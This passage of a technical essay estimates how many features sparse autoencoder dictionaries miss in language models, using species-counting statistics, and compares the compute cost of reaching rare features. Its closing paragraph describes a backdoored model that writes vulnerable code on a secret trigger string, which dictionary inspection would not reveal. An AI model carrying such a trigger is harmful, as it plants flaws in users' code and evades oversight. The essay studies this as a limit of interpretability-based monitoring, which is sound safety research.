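The difficulty is how much the answer depends on the settings. On the west coast of Britain, halving the ruler makes the measured length only about 19% longer. By contrast, with 32 latents firing per token, the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 implies roughly these widths:

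| Tolerated error | Latents needed |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 220,000 |
| 0.30 | 16 million |
| 0.25 | 1 billion |
| 0.20 or less | no number is enough |

The larger numbers are long extrapolations, and the curve describes the results of training, which may be far from the best possible. But the numbers show that "GPT-4 has 16 million features at this tolerance" would mean little without a reason to choose that tolerance over a slightly different one.

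The comparison with species has a different weakness. Biologists disagree about how to define a species, but most reasonable definitions separate cats from dogs, so the count isn't arbitrary. For features, the choice of unit can determine whether the count converges. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues' count of subcomponents levelled off, while the count of transcoder latents for the same model kept growing.

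Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several widths and using the one that best suits the task, though they can't predict which one that will be. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and their evidence doesn't rule out that a different method would find them.

### Which questions about convergence remain

If a model has no absolute number of features, the claim that a dictionary has found 1% of them is meaningful only if it specifies the unit and the tolerance. Olah's claim that there are a hundred times more features than the largest dictionary found has the same problem.

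The shape of the frequency curve is more robust. Suppose we split every feature into $m$ equally common parts that never occur together. If the original frequencies followed $p_i = p_1 \, i^{-s}$, the frequency at rank $r$ in the new list is approximately

$$p_1 \, m^{s-1} \, r^{-s}$$

The exponent is the same, so researchers can disagree about how finely to divide features and still agree on how heavy the tail is. (Dividing common features more finely than rare ones, as tiling does, would change the exponent.) When $s = 1$, the factor $m^{s-1}$ is also 1, so the curve stays in place and extends to a rank $m$ times as high. Since the measured exponents are close to 1, researchers can't tell from the curve whether a dictionary has divided features too finely.

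The width test still makes sense if researchers state how they decide that two units are the same, though they should expect different answers for different kinds of unit. The agreement test would need to change. It could check whether two training runs need the same number of latents to reach the same error, as well as whether they find the same latents.

The data test is the least affected. For a single trained dictionary, the number of latents that have fired so far and the number that would fire for the first time in another billion tokens are both well defined, whatever the latents represent.

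## Estimating unseen features from firing counts

Ecologists have worked for decades on estimating how many new species further searching would find. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He trapped 118 species only once, 74 twice and 44 three times, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Corbet's counts alone are enough to calculate an estimate of about 75.

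The same methods can estimate how many of a dictionary's latents would fire for the first time if the model processed more text. They are much less useful for features that have no latent.

### Corbet's butterflies

Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, explain the formula that the statisticians Good and Toulmin published in 1956. Suppose Corbet would trap a given species $\lambda$ times on average in two years. If catches are independent, the chance of trapping it exactly $k$ times is $P(k) = e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k/k!$. For a second trip $t$ times as long as the first, the chance of missing the species on the first trip and finding it on the second is

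$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-t\lambda}\right) = t\,P(1) - t^2 P(2) + t^3 P(3) - \dots$$

Nobody knows $\lambda$, and it differs between species. But if we add this up over all species, each $P(k)$ becomes the expected number of species trapped $k$ times, and Corbet had counted those. Writing $\Phi_k$ for the counts, we get

$$\text{new species} \approx t\,\Phi_1 - t^2\,\Phi_2 + t^3\,\Phi_3 - \dots$$

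Another two years means $t = 1$, so the estimate is

$$118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + 29 - 22 + 20 - 19 + 20 - 15 + 12 - 14 + 6 - 12 + 6 = 75$$

The formula breaks down for longer trips because the powers of $t$ grow so fast. For four more years, it predicts 8,388 new species from the same fifteen counts, but −188,220 if we leave out the last one.

Orlitsky and colleagues cut the series off at a random point and average over the possible cut-offs, so that errors of opposite sign mostly cancel. This works for $t$ up to a multiple of $\log n$, where $n$ is the size of the original sample, so going from a sample of 10 million to one of a billion raises the largest workable $t$ by only about 29%. They also prove that no method that works for every possible set of frequencies can handle a much larger $t$.

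### Missing share and missing number

A simpler question is how likely the next butterfly is to belong to a new species. Good published an estimator for this in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts, the purpose was codebreaking. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of species seen once, divided by the sample size:

$$\text{chance that the next one is new} \approx \frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

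In the word "bananas", two of the seven letters (b and s) appear once, so the estimated chance that the next letter is a new one is 2/7.

The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, the total frequency of everything unseen, is very accurate for large samples. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) shows that its mean squared error is at most about $0.608/n$ for $n$ independent draws. For 10 million draws, that is a typical error of at most about 0.025 percentage points. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) proves that the expected missing mass depends almost entirely on the expected counts in the sample, and hardly at all on the number of species.

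That also means the missing mass doesn't reveal the number of unseen species. An unseen share of 0.1% could be a thousand species or a billion. The ecologist Anne Chao's estimator gives a lower bound on the number:

$$\Phi_0 \ge \frac{\Phi_1^2}{2\,\Phi_2}$$

For Corbet's data, this is $118^2/148$, or about 94 species. The estimate is exact on average if every species has the same $\lambda$, and too low if $\lambda$ varies.

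The counts provide no useful upper bound. In *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013), Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues started with a soil sample of 26,079 bacteria from 2,880 species and constructed three communities that could have produced it, with 10,000, 100,000 and one million species. The communities differed only in the number of rare species, which together made up 0.5% of the bacteria in each.

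Chao's estimator can even rank two communities in the wrong order. In another invented example, its estimate for one community was almost ten times its estimate for a second, which really had twenty times as many species as the first. If researchers used the estimator to decide which of two language models has more features, they could make the same mistake.

Haegeman and colleagues recommend measures that give rare species less weight. One is $1/\sum q_i^2$, where $q_i$ is the share of individuals that belong to species $i$. It equals the number of species when all are equally common. For features with $s = 1$, it is 173 if there are 12 million features and 276 if there are a billion. One can estimate such a number reliably, but only because it depends little on the long tail.

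### Heaps' law

If the frequencies follow a power law, we can extrapolate further. A feature has probably appeared in $n$ tokens if its expected count, $n p_i$, is at least 1. With $p_i = p_1 i^{-s}$, this includes the features up to rank

$$i \approx (n\,p_1)^{1/s}$$

For $s$ above 1, the number of distinct features seen therefore grows as $n^{1/s}$. This is Heaps' law, best known for describing how vocabulary grows with the length of a text. Ten times as much text contains 8.4 times as many distinct features if $s = 1.08$, and 4.6 times as many if $s = 1.5$. The law holds only while the number of features seen is far below the total, since a finite list eventually runs out.

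Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, turns this into an estimator. Under a power law, the share of the seen species that have been seen exactly once settles at $1/s$. (Corbet himself remarked that this share seemed to stay constant over time.) If $S$ is the number of species seen so far, the prediction is

$$\text{new species} \approx S\left((1+t)^{\Phi_1/S} - 1\right)$$

This avoids the $\log n$ limit by assuming a shape for the tail. If that assumption is wrong, the sample may contain no evidence of the error.

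### When one token has many features

A butterfly belongs to one species, but hundreds of features can be active on one token. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, treat each observation as a set of features. Their estimator is again $\Phi_1/n$, but it now estimates the expected number of new features on the next token, so it can be greater than 1. Its mean squared error grows in proportion to the average number of features per observation, which for latents is L0. They explain that estimation with $W$ features per observation is like solving $W$ separate estimation problems and adding up the errors.

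The three-parameter Indian buffet process is a power-law version of this setting. Diners in a line each take several dishes, some that earlier diners have tried and some new. Diners stand for tokens and dishes for features. The expected number of new features on token $n+1$ falls roughly as $n^{1/s-1}$, and the total again grows as $n^{1/s}$. Ayed and colleagues show that using the corresponding prior, with its overall rate estimated from the data, again gives $\Phi_1/n$ as the predicted number of new features on the next token.

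Their model assumes that each feature appears on a token independently of the others. This is false for features like "short" and "starts with S", and for the latents of a TopK dictionary, which compete for a fixed number of places on each token. Eriksson instead requires only that no observation contains more than some fixed number of species. A TopK dictionary meets this requirement because at most $k$ latents fire on each token.

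### A worked example

Take an invented dictionary with a million latents, 32 of which may fire on each token. An experimenter runs it on 10 million tokens and counts how often each latent fires. About 700,000 latents fire hundreds of times or more. The rest have these counts:

| Times fired | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 174,187 | 57,394 | 34,649 | 19,308 | 9,180 | 3,625 | 1,204 | 344 | 86 | 19 | 4 |

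By the usual test, 174,187 latents are dead because they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Another 57,394 fired exactly once. Dividing that count by the 10 million tokens gives the Good–Turing estimate of 0.0057 new latents per token. At that rate, about 5,700 of the "dead" latents would fire in the next million tokens.

For another 10 million tokens, the Good–Toulmin formula gives

$$57{,}394 - 34{,}649 + 19{,}308 - 9{,}180 + 3{,}625 - 1{,}204 + 344 - 86 + 19 - 4 = 35{,}567$$

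This leaves out the 700,000 common latents, whose terms cancel on average. With them included, Eriksson's bound would cap the typical error at about 7,200, however strongly the latents on a token depend on each other. Chao's formula gives 47,535 as the minimum number of silent latents that can fire.

We can check these answers because the example is invented. The table comes from 100,000 latents that each fire twice per 10 million tokens on average, 100,000 that each fire once per 20 million on average, and 100,000 that can never fire. Over another 10 million tokens, an average of 35,567 silent latents would fire for the first time, exactly as predicted. Of the silent latents, 74,187 can fire, so Chao's lower bound is correct but well below the true number.

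### Features without a latent

All these estimates apply only to the dictionary's million latents, so the number seen firing can't exceed a million, however much text is added. If the network has a feature with no latent, its occurrences end up in the reconstruction error or activate latents for other things, and the feature is never counted among those that fired once.

Firing counts might show how many of a dictionary's latents have yet to fire, but not how many features the dictionary lacks. Corbet would have had the same problem if he could record only the species in a field guide printed before he left. Every latent in a dictionary of 512 could fire thousands of times, making $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ both zero. The estimators would then predict no unseen features, even if the network had millions of features.

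Heaps' law is misleading for the same reason. In the worked example, 7% of the latents that fired did so exactly once. If that share equaled $1/s$, where $s$ measures how steeply feature frequencies fall, $s$ would be about 14, which is absurd. The share is low because the dictionary has a fixed width and most of its latents fire often.

No published study appears to have applied Good–Turing, Chao's estimator or capture–recapture to sparse autoencoder latents. The closest work is probably by Gerasimov and colleagues, who measured how often each latent reappears across training runs but didn't use this to estimate a total.

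### Errors of the dead-latent test

The estimators could still improve the test for dead latents. Consider a latent that fires on 8 in every 100 million tokens. Its expected count in 10 million tokens is 0.8, so the chance that it stays silent is

$$e^{-0.8} \approx 45\%$$

The usual test would therefore misclassify this working latent as dead about 45% of the time. With 100 million tokens, the error rate falls to 0.03%, but a latent ten times as rare then has the same 45% chance of being misclassified, so a larger sample only moves the problem to rarer latents.

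When a rare latent does fire, its measured frequency tends to be too high, because the sample has to contain at least one firing for the latent to be recorded at all. Lee and Böhme give the size of this bias. If the true frequency is $p$, the average measured frequency among samples that contain at least one firing is

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^n}$$

For the latent above, that is 1.8 times the true value. A latent's measured frequency is either zero or at least one in 10 million, so the rare end of a rank-frequency plot is unreliable even if each latent matches exactly one feature.

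Ayed and colleagues suggest that geneticists could keep sequencing until their estimator predicts fewer new variants per genome than a chosen threshold. Similarly, an experimenter could run a dictionary on more text until the expected number of newly firing latents per million tokens is small, instead of always stopping at 10 million tokens. For moderate amounts of text, running the extra tokens is easier than predicting what they would show, whereas Corbet would have had to return to Malaya for more data.

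One can also identify live latents without counting firings. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) classifies a latent as alive if its encoder template and decoder direction have a cosine similarity above 0.1. In the dictionaries it studies, this similarity splits the latents into two well-separated groups, so the exact cut-off makes little difference. The test doesn't depend on how much text one uses, but it is only a practical filter, since a latent could pass and still never fire.

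The rules for calling a latent dead during training can be much stricter than the 10-million-token test. Gerasimov and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired for more than 20 batches of 8,192 tokens, or about 164,000 tokens. A latent that fires once in a million tokens has an 85% chance of not firing in any given stretch of that length. The extra loss term for dead latents may then pull it away from the rare feature it was learning, which would remove some rare latents before they are counted.

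### Correlated tokens

The calculations so far treat tokens as independent draws, but text is bursty. An article about Alcatraz mentions the prison many times, while most articles never mention it. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, a thesis on language modelling, compared Good–Turing estimates for unseen word sequences with their actual frequency in new text. The estimates were off, and the thesis suggests this is because successive word sequences aren't independent.

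The dead-latent test is less reliable when firings come in bursts. Suppose the latent that fires on 8 in 100 million tokens does so in bursts of five. A sample of 10 million tokens then contains 0.16 bursts on average instead of 0.8 separate firings, and the chance that the latent never fires in the sample rises from 45% to 85%.

Repeated firing within a document also biases the estimates downwards. A latent that fires five times in the only document that activates it is counted as five firings, although the experimenter has come across it only once. If every rare latent fired at least twice in each document that activated it, $\Phi_1$, the number of latents that fired exactly once, would be close to zero. The Good–Turing estimate would then be close to zero too, no matter how many latents had yet to fire.

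Counting documents instead of tokens should largely fix this. Eriksson makes the same point about trapping butterflies, where independence is more plausible between days than between individual catches. But counting documents shrinks the sample. If documents average 1,000 tokens, 10 million tokens give only 10,000 observations. A document can also activate far more latents than a token can, which weakens Eriksson's guarantee because the guarantee depends on the maximum number of latents one observation can activate.

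### Distorted counts

Even perfect counts of latents would give distorted counts of features, because absorption and hedging change how often latents fire. These estimators are unusually sensitive to that distortion because they depend heavily on the latents that fired once or twice.

Splitting can greatly inflate the estimate of unseen features. Suppose a feature occurs 1,000 times in the sample and the dictionary has divided it among 1,000 latents, each of which fires once on average. About 368 of them will fire exactly once, 184 twice, and 368 not at all. Chao's formula gives $368^2/(2 \times 184) = 368$ unseen latents, which is correct, but there are no unseen features because all of these latents belong to one that was seen.

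The ultralow density cluster that Bricken and colleagues found would cause a similar problem. In a sample of 10 million tokens, most of the cluster's latents that fired at all would fire only once or twice, so a forecast based on those counts would mostly predict additional uninterpretable latents.

### Extrapolating over widths

Learning about features that have no latent requires changing the dictionary. The most obvious way is to train dictionaries of several widths, plot the number of distinct features found against width, and extrapolate the curve.

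In existing data, counts grow fairly smoothly with dictionary width. The number of latents in Bussmann and Leask's Frankenstein collection for GPT-2 small grew roughly as the 0.95 power of the width of the largest dictionary in it. The number of alive latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries grew roughly as the 0.70 power of width. Extending this second curve to a dictionary 32 times as wide as the largest gives about 130 million alive latents. The first curve is the better guide to new information, because many latents in a wider dictionary only re-express what a narrower one already had, as Bussmann and Leask found.

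As a butterfly collector approaches the last species, new ones become scarce and the number seen only once falls, so the collector can tell that few remain. The number of features found doesn't level off this way as dictionaries get wider, because training doesn't sample features at random. In the simplest version of Michaud and colleagues' allocation model, a dictionary of $N$ latents finds exactly the $N$ most common features, so the count rises in a straight line until every feature has been found. A network with 50 million features and one with 5 billion would therefore give identical results for every dictionary narrower than 50 million latents.

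For the same reason, we can't interpret the growth exponent as the $1/s$ of Heaps' law. In this model, $D(N)$ grows in proportion to $N$ for any $s$. Where real curves grow more slowly, the cause could be dead latents, splitting or tiling, and we can't tell from any of these how many features remain.

### Capture–recapture across training runs

Ecologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake can catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 30% of the fish. With catches of size $n_1$ and $n_2$ and an overlap of $m$,

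$$\text{total} \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Two training runs of the same dictionary look like two such catches. Paulo and Belrose found a 30% overlap between dictionaries of 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B, which gives

$$\frac{131{,}072^2}{0.30 \times 131{,}072} \approx 437{,}000$$

Capture-recapture gives a poor estimate of the number of features because it assumes that the two samples are independent and that every feature is equally easy to detect.

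The runs aren't independent, because they use the same language model, the same training objective and often the same text. Gerasimov and colleagues gave every run the same activations in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. None of the 96 runs could find a feature that didn't occur in that text.

Features also differ greatly in how easy they are to detect, and rarity is only part of the reason. Lim and colleagues could identify the stable latent in a pair 87% of the time using six statistics from a single run, compared with 61% using frequency alone.

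The estimate can be far too low when some features are easier to find than others. Suppose two runs each find the same 39,000 common features and fill their other 92,000 latents with a random selection from 100 million rarer ones. The random selections would share only about 85 features, so the overlap would be 30% and the formula would give about 440,000 features, when the true number is over 200 times as large.

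The estimate can also be too high. If the unmatched latents are arbitrary axes in a subspace that both runs found, they aren't separate features, and more runs don't solve this. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, about 1,600 latents in each run reappeared in no more than four of the other 95 runs. Over all 96 runs, these latents amount to between about 31,000 and 154,000 distinct directions, compared with roughly 8,600 stable latents in a single run. The total would therefore depend mostly on the latents with the least evidence of being features.

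The estimate would also depend on the rule for matching latents. Since the overlap is in the denominator, a rule that matched 60% of latents instead of 30% would halve the estimate to about 218,000. Some choices matter less. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same matches whether or not they required one-to-one pairing.

Overlap also varies a lot with the setting. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether latents from one run carried over to four others in three settings, which included layers of the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Of the 640 latents sampled in each setting, 50, 211 and 368 carried over to all four runs. Differences between the models might explain this range, but Lim and colleagues saw a similar one within a single language model when they changed only the number of active latents. At two of their three settings,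 stability also rose with the amount of training, so training the dictionaries longer would lower the estimated number of features. Since the estimate changes this much while the language model stays the same, it mostly reflects the training method.

### Extrapolating the frequency threshold

The threshold experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet suggests an approach that avoids firing counts. A concept had an even chance of getting its own latent if its frequency in text was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. If a model forms features only for concepts above some minimum frequency $f_{\min}$, a complete dictionary would need roughly

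$$N \approx \frac{1}{f_{\min}}$$

alive latents. The frequencies come from text, so splitting and absorption don't distort them, and no one has to match latents between dictionaries.

Nobody knows $f_{\min}$. Take a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. If it forms a feature for anything it has seen at least 10,000 times, $f_{\min}$ is one in a billion and the dictionary needs about a billion latents. If 100 examples are enough, it needs about 100 billion. The rank-frequency exponent $s$ matters much less. Suppose the 12 millionth most common feature has a frequency of one in 12 million. Extending the list to features with a frequency of one in a billion would bring the total to a billion if $s = 1$, about 720 million if $s = 1.08$, and about 480 million if $s = 1.2$.

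One could try to measure $f_{\min}$ by asking the model about increasingly rare things, such as towns or minor novelists, and finding how often something must appear in the training data for the model to know about it. But the model can know about things that have no feature of their own, so a complete dictionary might need far fewer latents than this method suggests.

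## What it costs to reach the rare features

The threshold rule for Claude 3 Sonnet implies that a dictionary would need about 83 times as many alive latents as the largest one had to reach concepts that appear once in a billion tokens. This would take about 7,000 times as much compute, because a wider dictionary needs more compute per token and more tokens.

### Why compute grows with the square of the width

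Suppose a dictionary must see a feature $m$ times to learn it. If the feature occurs with frequency $f$, training takes $m/f$ tokens. On each token, the encoder compares an activation vector of $d$ numbers with $N$ templates, which takes about $2dN$ arithmetic operations. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, explain that this comparison is the bottleneck, because efficient code can skip the inactive latents in every other step. The total compute is therefore roughly

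$$C \approx 2dN \times \frac{m}{f}$$

A dictionary of $N$ alive latents reaches concepts with a frequency of about $1/N$. Putting $f = 1/N$ into the formula gives

$$C \approx 2dm\,N^2$$

For a sense of scale, take the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters and 8,192 dimensions, and suppose its training used 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Nobody has measured $m$ for a large model, but the GPT-4 dictionary had 16 million latents and 40 billion training tokens, so a feature that occurs once in 16 million tokens would have appeared about 2,500 times. With $m = 2{,}500$ and no dead latents, a dictionary for one layer would cost:

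| Latents | Rarest concepts it reaches | Training tokens | Compute, relative to training the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 30 billion | 0.14% |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 250 billion | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 2.5 trillion | 10 times |
| 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 25 trillion | 1,000 times |

If the model had 80 layers, a billion-latent dictionary for each would take nearly 800 times as much compute as training the model. Templeton and colleagues likewise thought that finding all the features in all the layers of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training it did. They called this untenable and said the field needed significantly more efficient algorithms.

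The 10-billion row also needs more text than the model was trained on. In 10 trillion tokens, something must occur at least once every 4 billion tokens to appear 2,500 times. Repeating the same text may not help much, since *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* found that extra passes don't make up for too little distinct data. If the model formed a feature from 100 examples, a dictionary that needs 2,500 can't learn it from the model's training text at any width.

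The factor of 7,000 assumes that the share of dead latents stays the same. If alive latents kept growing only as the 0.70 power of width, as they did across the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, the factor would be about 46,000. If frequencies fell more steeply than $1/N$, each additional feature would be rarer and need more text. With a rank-frequency exponent of 1.5, the factor would be about 63,000.

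The scaling laws that Templeton and colleagues measured suggest that slightly less compute is needed, because the number of latents that gave the lowest loss rose somewhat faster than the number of training steps. If the best number of latents grows with compute $C$ as $C^{0.55}$ and the best number of steps as $C^{0.45}$ (made-up exponents that fit this pattern), then 83 times as many latents would take about 3,100 times the compute.

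But that dictionary would train on only 37 times as much text, so a feature at its frequency threshold would appear less than half as many times as before. The split that gives the lowest loss may therefore be poor for finding rare features. Gao and colleagues call choosing a dictionary's size this way "arguably unprincipled", because the latents matter more than the reconstructions.

### Doing less work on each token

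One way to reduce the compute is to compare each token with only some of the templates. Templeton and colleagues suggested borrowing the mixture-of-experts design, which many language models use, and Mudide and colleagues built such a dictionary, called a Switch SAE. It consists of many small dictionaries, or experts. A router computes a probability for each expert and sends the activation vector to the most probable one. Only that expert's latents can fire, and the expert's output is multiplied by the router's probability so that training can adjust the router. An extra loss term penalizes uneven use of the experts. With $E$ experts of equal size, the compute per token falls by a factor of about $E$.

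On GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often reached the same reconstruction error as TopK dictionaries with about a tenth of the compute. They did worse than TopK dictionaries of the same total width, though the gap shrank as width grew. With 128 experts, a Switch SAE used 128 times less compute per token but roughly matched an ordinary ReLU dictionary.

Because compute grows with the square of the dictionary width $N$, a tenfold reduction in compute allows only about three times as many latents. The reduction could be larger if the number of experts grew with the dictionary while each expert stayed the same size. Compute per token would then barely change, and total compute would grow roughly in proportion to $N$ instead of $N^2$.

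Features don't divide neatly into groups that never occur together, so several experts may need a copy of the same feature. In Switch SAEs, 5% to 10% of latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with almost none in TopK dictionaries. These duplicates waste capacity and would inflate a count of latents.

Duplication could be worse for rare features. If the router spreads a rare feature's occurrences over four experts, each copy gets about a quarter of the examples, which may be too few to learn from. Mudide and colleagues measured reconstruction error, which gives rare features little weight, so their results don't show whether Switch SAEs find rare concepts as efficiently as they reduce error.

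### Making rare features common

A second approach is to raise $f$ by choosing the training text. Muhamed and colleagues did this by continuing to train a dictionary on physics-related text. The result, which they call a specialised SAE, doesn't have to be wider than the original. Each experiment took less than 12 hours on four graphics processors.

Retrieving passages similar in meaning to a small sample of physics text worked better than matching keywords, especially when the dictionary was tested on physics text in a different format. Training repeatedly on the sample itself improved results on similar text but worsened them on the other format, apparently because the dictionary learned the sample's style.

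Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective so that rare features would count for more. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss. Theirs minimizes

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\,t L_j}\right)$$

where $L_j$ is the loss on example $j$ and $t$ sets how strongly the worst examples dominate. Suppose a batch has 999 tokens with a loss of 1 and a single token with a loss of 10. In the ordinary average, that token gets 0.1% of the weight. With $t = 1$, it gets 89%. Muhamed and colleagues found that this improved the detection of concepts at the expense of some precision in controlling them. But the objective favours tokens that the dictionary reconstructs badly, whatever the reason. Some of the extra weight will go to tokens with persistent errors that no rare feature causes.

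Their main practical test used short biographies. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so that it could rely on gender. They then removed latents related to gender. Using the specialised dictionary for this raised accuracy on the worst-classified group by 12.5%. This is good evidence that specialised dictionaries can be useful, but gender is a common concept, so the evidence that they reach rare concepts comes mainly from the physics experiment.

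Specialised dictionaries save compute for much the same reason that a Switch SAE does. Suppose the features divide into $K$ equal subjects, each with its own text. A dictionary for one subject needs $1/K$ of the latents and $1/K$ of the tokens, so training it takes $1/K^2$ of the compute needed for a complete dictionary. Training one for every subject would take $1/K$ of that compute. In practice, each specialised dictionary would also need latents for grammar and other common features, and someone would have to list the subjects.

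### Learning from fewer examples

A third approach is to reduce $m$, the number of times a feature must appear. Vafaii and colleagues start from the observation that ordinary training improves rare features slowly. If a feature is active with probability $p$, it contributes to only that share of the training updates. In a simplified case, the error in its learned direction after time $\tau$ shrinks as

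$$e^{-\eta p \tau}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $s = 1$ and 12 million features, the slowest direction takes at least 12 million times as long to learn as the fastest. Adam, the optimizer that most researchers use, rescales the updates and partly corrects this, but in a similar idealized calculation the ratio is still at least about 3,500.

Their method, BeFOND, uses natural gradients, which adjust each update for how much it changes the model's predictions. This divides out $p$, so the error shrinks as $e^{-\eta\tau}$ for common and rare features alike. The proof assumes that the active latents and their frequencies are already known. BeFOND also replaces the encoder with repeated rounds of inference, in which latents compete to explain the same evidence.

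Vafaii and colleagues tested this on SynthSAEBench data, with 16,384 latents for 16,384 features. The table gives the F1 score for the rarest quarter of the features. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | F1 on the rarest quarter |
|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.298 |
| Matryoshka | 0.405 |
| Matching Pursuit, which selects latents one at a time | 0.824 |
| Matryoshka, with a retuned training recipe | 0.846 |
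| BeFOND | 0.952 |

BeFOND clearly performed best, but retuning the Matryoshka dictionary closed most of the gap. Even the least common features weren't very rare. They fired about once in 2,000 inputs, so each appeared roughly 100,000 times during training. A concept at the threshold for a billion latents is 500,000 times rarer. BeFOND's early performance is more relevant to learning from few examples. It reached an F1 of 0.28 after 1,000 updates, when the rarest features had appeared about 1,000 times each. Versions that used ordinary gradients for learning, or for both learning and inference, scored lower even after 100,000 updates.

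On Gemma 2 2B, a BeFOND dictionary with 524,000 latents needed about 6 million training tokens to match a Gemma Scope dictionary at detecting concepts with a single latent. Gemma Scope was trained on 8 billion tokens, over 1,000 times as many. Most of that difference may have little to do with natural gradients, because Vafaii and colleagues also trained an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary on 50 million tokens, and its accuracy was 77.3%, almost the same as Gemma Scope's 77.35%. BatchTopK therefore needed at most about eight times as much text as BeFOND to reach that score, while BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long to train on the same amount of text.

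BeFOND later reached a higher accuracy of 78.9%, and it gained more from added width than the ordinary dictionaries did. But a concept that occurs once in 524,000 tokens would have appeared only about 11 times in 6 million tokens, so the early result probably reflects much more common concepts.

Methods that prevent dead latents don't necessarily help with rare features. Chaudhry and colleagues use an adaptive penalty that is larger, up to a maximum, for latents with low average activity. It is meant to suppress latents that represent nothing, but latents for rare features also have low average activity, so the penalty could discourage them too.

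### Three kinds of catalogue

Whether reaching the rare features takes too many resources depends on what the catalogue is for. A complete catalogue would list every feature in the model. A catalogue with a frequency cutoff would list every feature that occurs at least once in, say, 100 million tokens of some specified text. An on-demand catalogue would list the features for a subject when someone needs them.

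A heavy tail makes a complete catalogue infeasible with current methods. If one layer of the example model had 50 million features, finding them all would take about 2.4% of the compute used to train the model. With billions of features, it would take more compute than training did, and some features may appear too rarely in any available text to be found. A large improvement in efficiency could reduce the compute problem more easily than the shortage of examples. Anthropic's Chris Olah considers it uncertain, though not totally impossible, that researchers will find methods orders of magnitude more efficient.

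Cataloguing the features above a frequency cutoff may be feasible even with a heavy tail, because the compute required depends on the cutoff and not on how many features lie below it. A cutoff of one in 100 million would take about 10% of training compute per layer in the example, and each tenfold reduction in the cutoff multiplies the compute by 100. The dictionary would have to be wider than the table suggests, since a concept at the threshold has only about an even chance of getting a latent. A catalogue with a cutoff would also be easier to check than a complete one. A feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens should appear about ten times in a billion tokens, so a large enough sample would contain examples of any missing feature, if researchers could recognize them.

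An on-demand catalogue takes the fewest resources, and it can include rare features as long as someone can collect text on the subject. Even with existing dictionaries, Templeton and colleagues had too many latents to inspect one by one, so they gave the model prompts about a concept and looked for latents that fired on all of them but not on unrelated prompts.

On-demand catalogues lose part of the advantage that dictionaries have over probes. A probe needs a set of examples for each concept, whereas Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary only has to be trained once and can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. A specialised dictionary can still reveal such concepts within its subject, but someone has to choose the subject. In their case studies, probes built from the same few examples did worse than dictionary features. The researchers couldn't interpret the probes'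 directions and in most cases couldn't use them to steer the model. Probes might do better with more examples.

### Whether rare features matter

One could argue that finding rare features isn't worth the effort, because they are rarely active. Under some power laws, a dictionary that contains 1% of the features covers most feature occurrences.

That is reasonable if the goal is to explain most of what a model does on ordinary text, but it is less convincing for safety. In training, equally strong features count in proportion to how often they occur, so a formatting habit on one token in 1,000 counts a million times as much as a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens and is involved in giving advice on making a pathogen. The harm per occurrence could easily differ by more than that. If a widely used model processes a trillion tokens a day, the rarer feature still fires about 1,000 times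 a day. Muhamed and colleagues argue similarly for their training objective, on the grounds that minimizing the average loss can overlook rare features that represent safety violations.

A good reply to this argument is that important concepts may also have common, general features. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for security vulnerabilities in their smallest dictionary. It fires on vulnerable code and on images of people bypassing security measures, and strengthening it made the model write code with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. The researchers hope that if a dictionary's training text includes abstract discussion of a danger, its latents will also catch specific instances. If so, monitoring for dangerous behaviour might not require a latent for each variety.

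Templeton and colleagues call the evidence for this very preliminary, and say they haven't shown that any of their latents are useful for safety. Feature absorption might also stop a general latent from firing on a specific case, although this should be less of a problem for the rarest cases, which have no latent of their own to fire instead. A general latent may also give too little detail. A latent for dangerous or illegal things might be enough to flag biological weapons, but not to distinguish them from other dangers.

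General features help least when a behaviour depends on an arbitrary trigger. Suppose someone secretly trains a model to write vulnerable code whenever a prompt contains a meaningless string. The string never occurs in ordinary text, so a dictionary trained on such text would have no latent for it. The attacker can still use the string as often as they like. The general latent for security vulnerabilities might fire once the model starts writing the code, but searching the dictionary beforehand wouldn't reveal the trigger.
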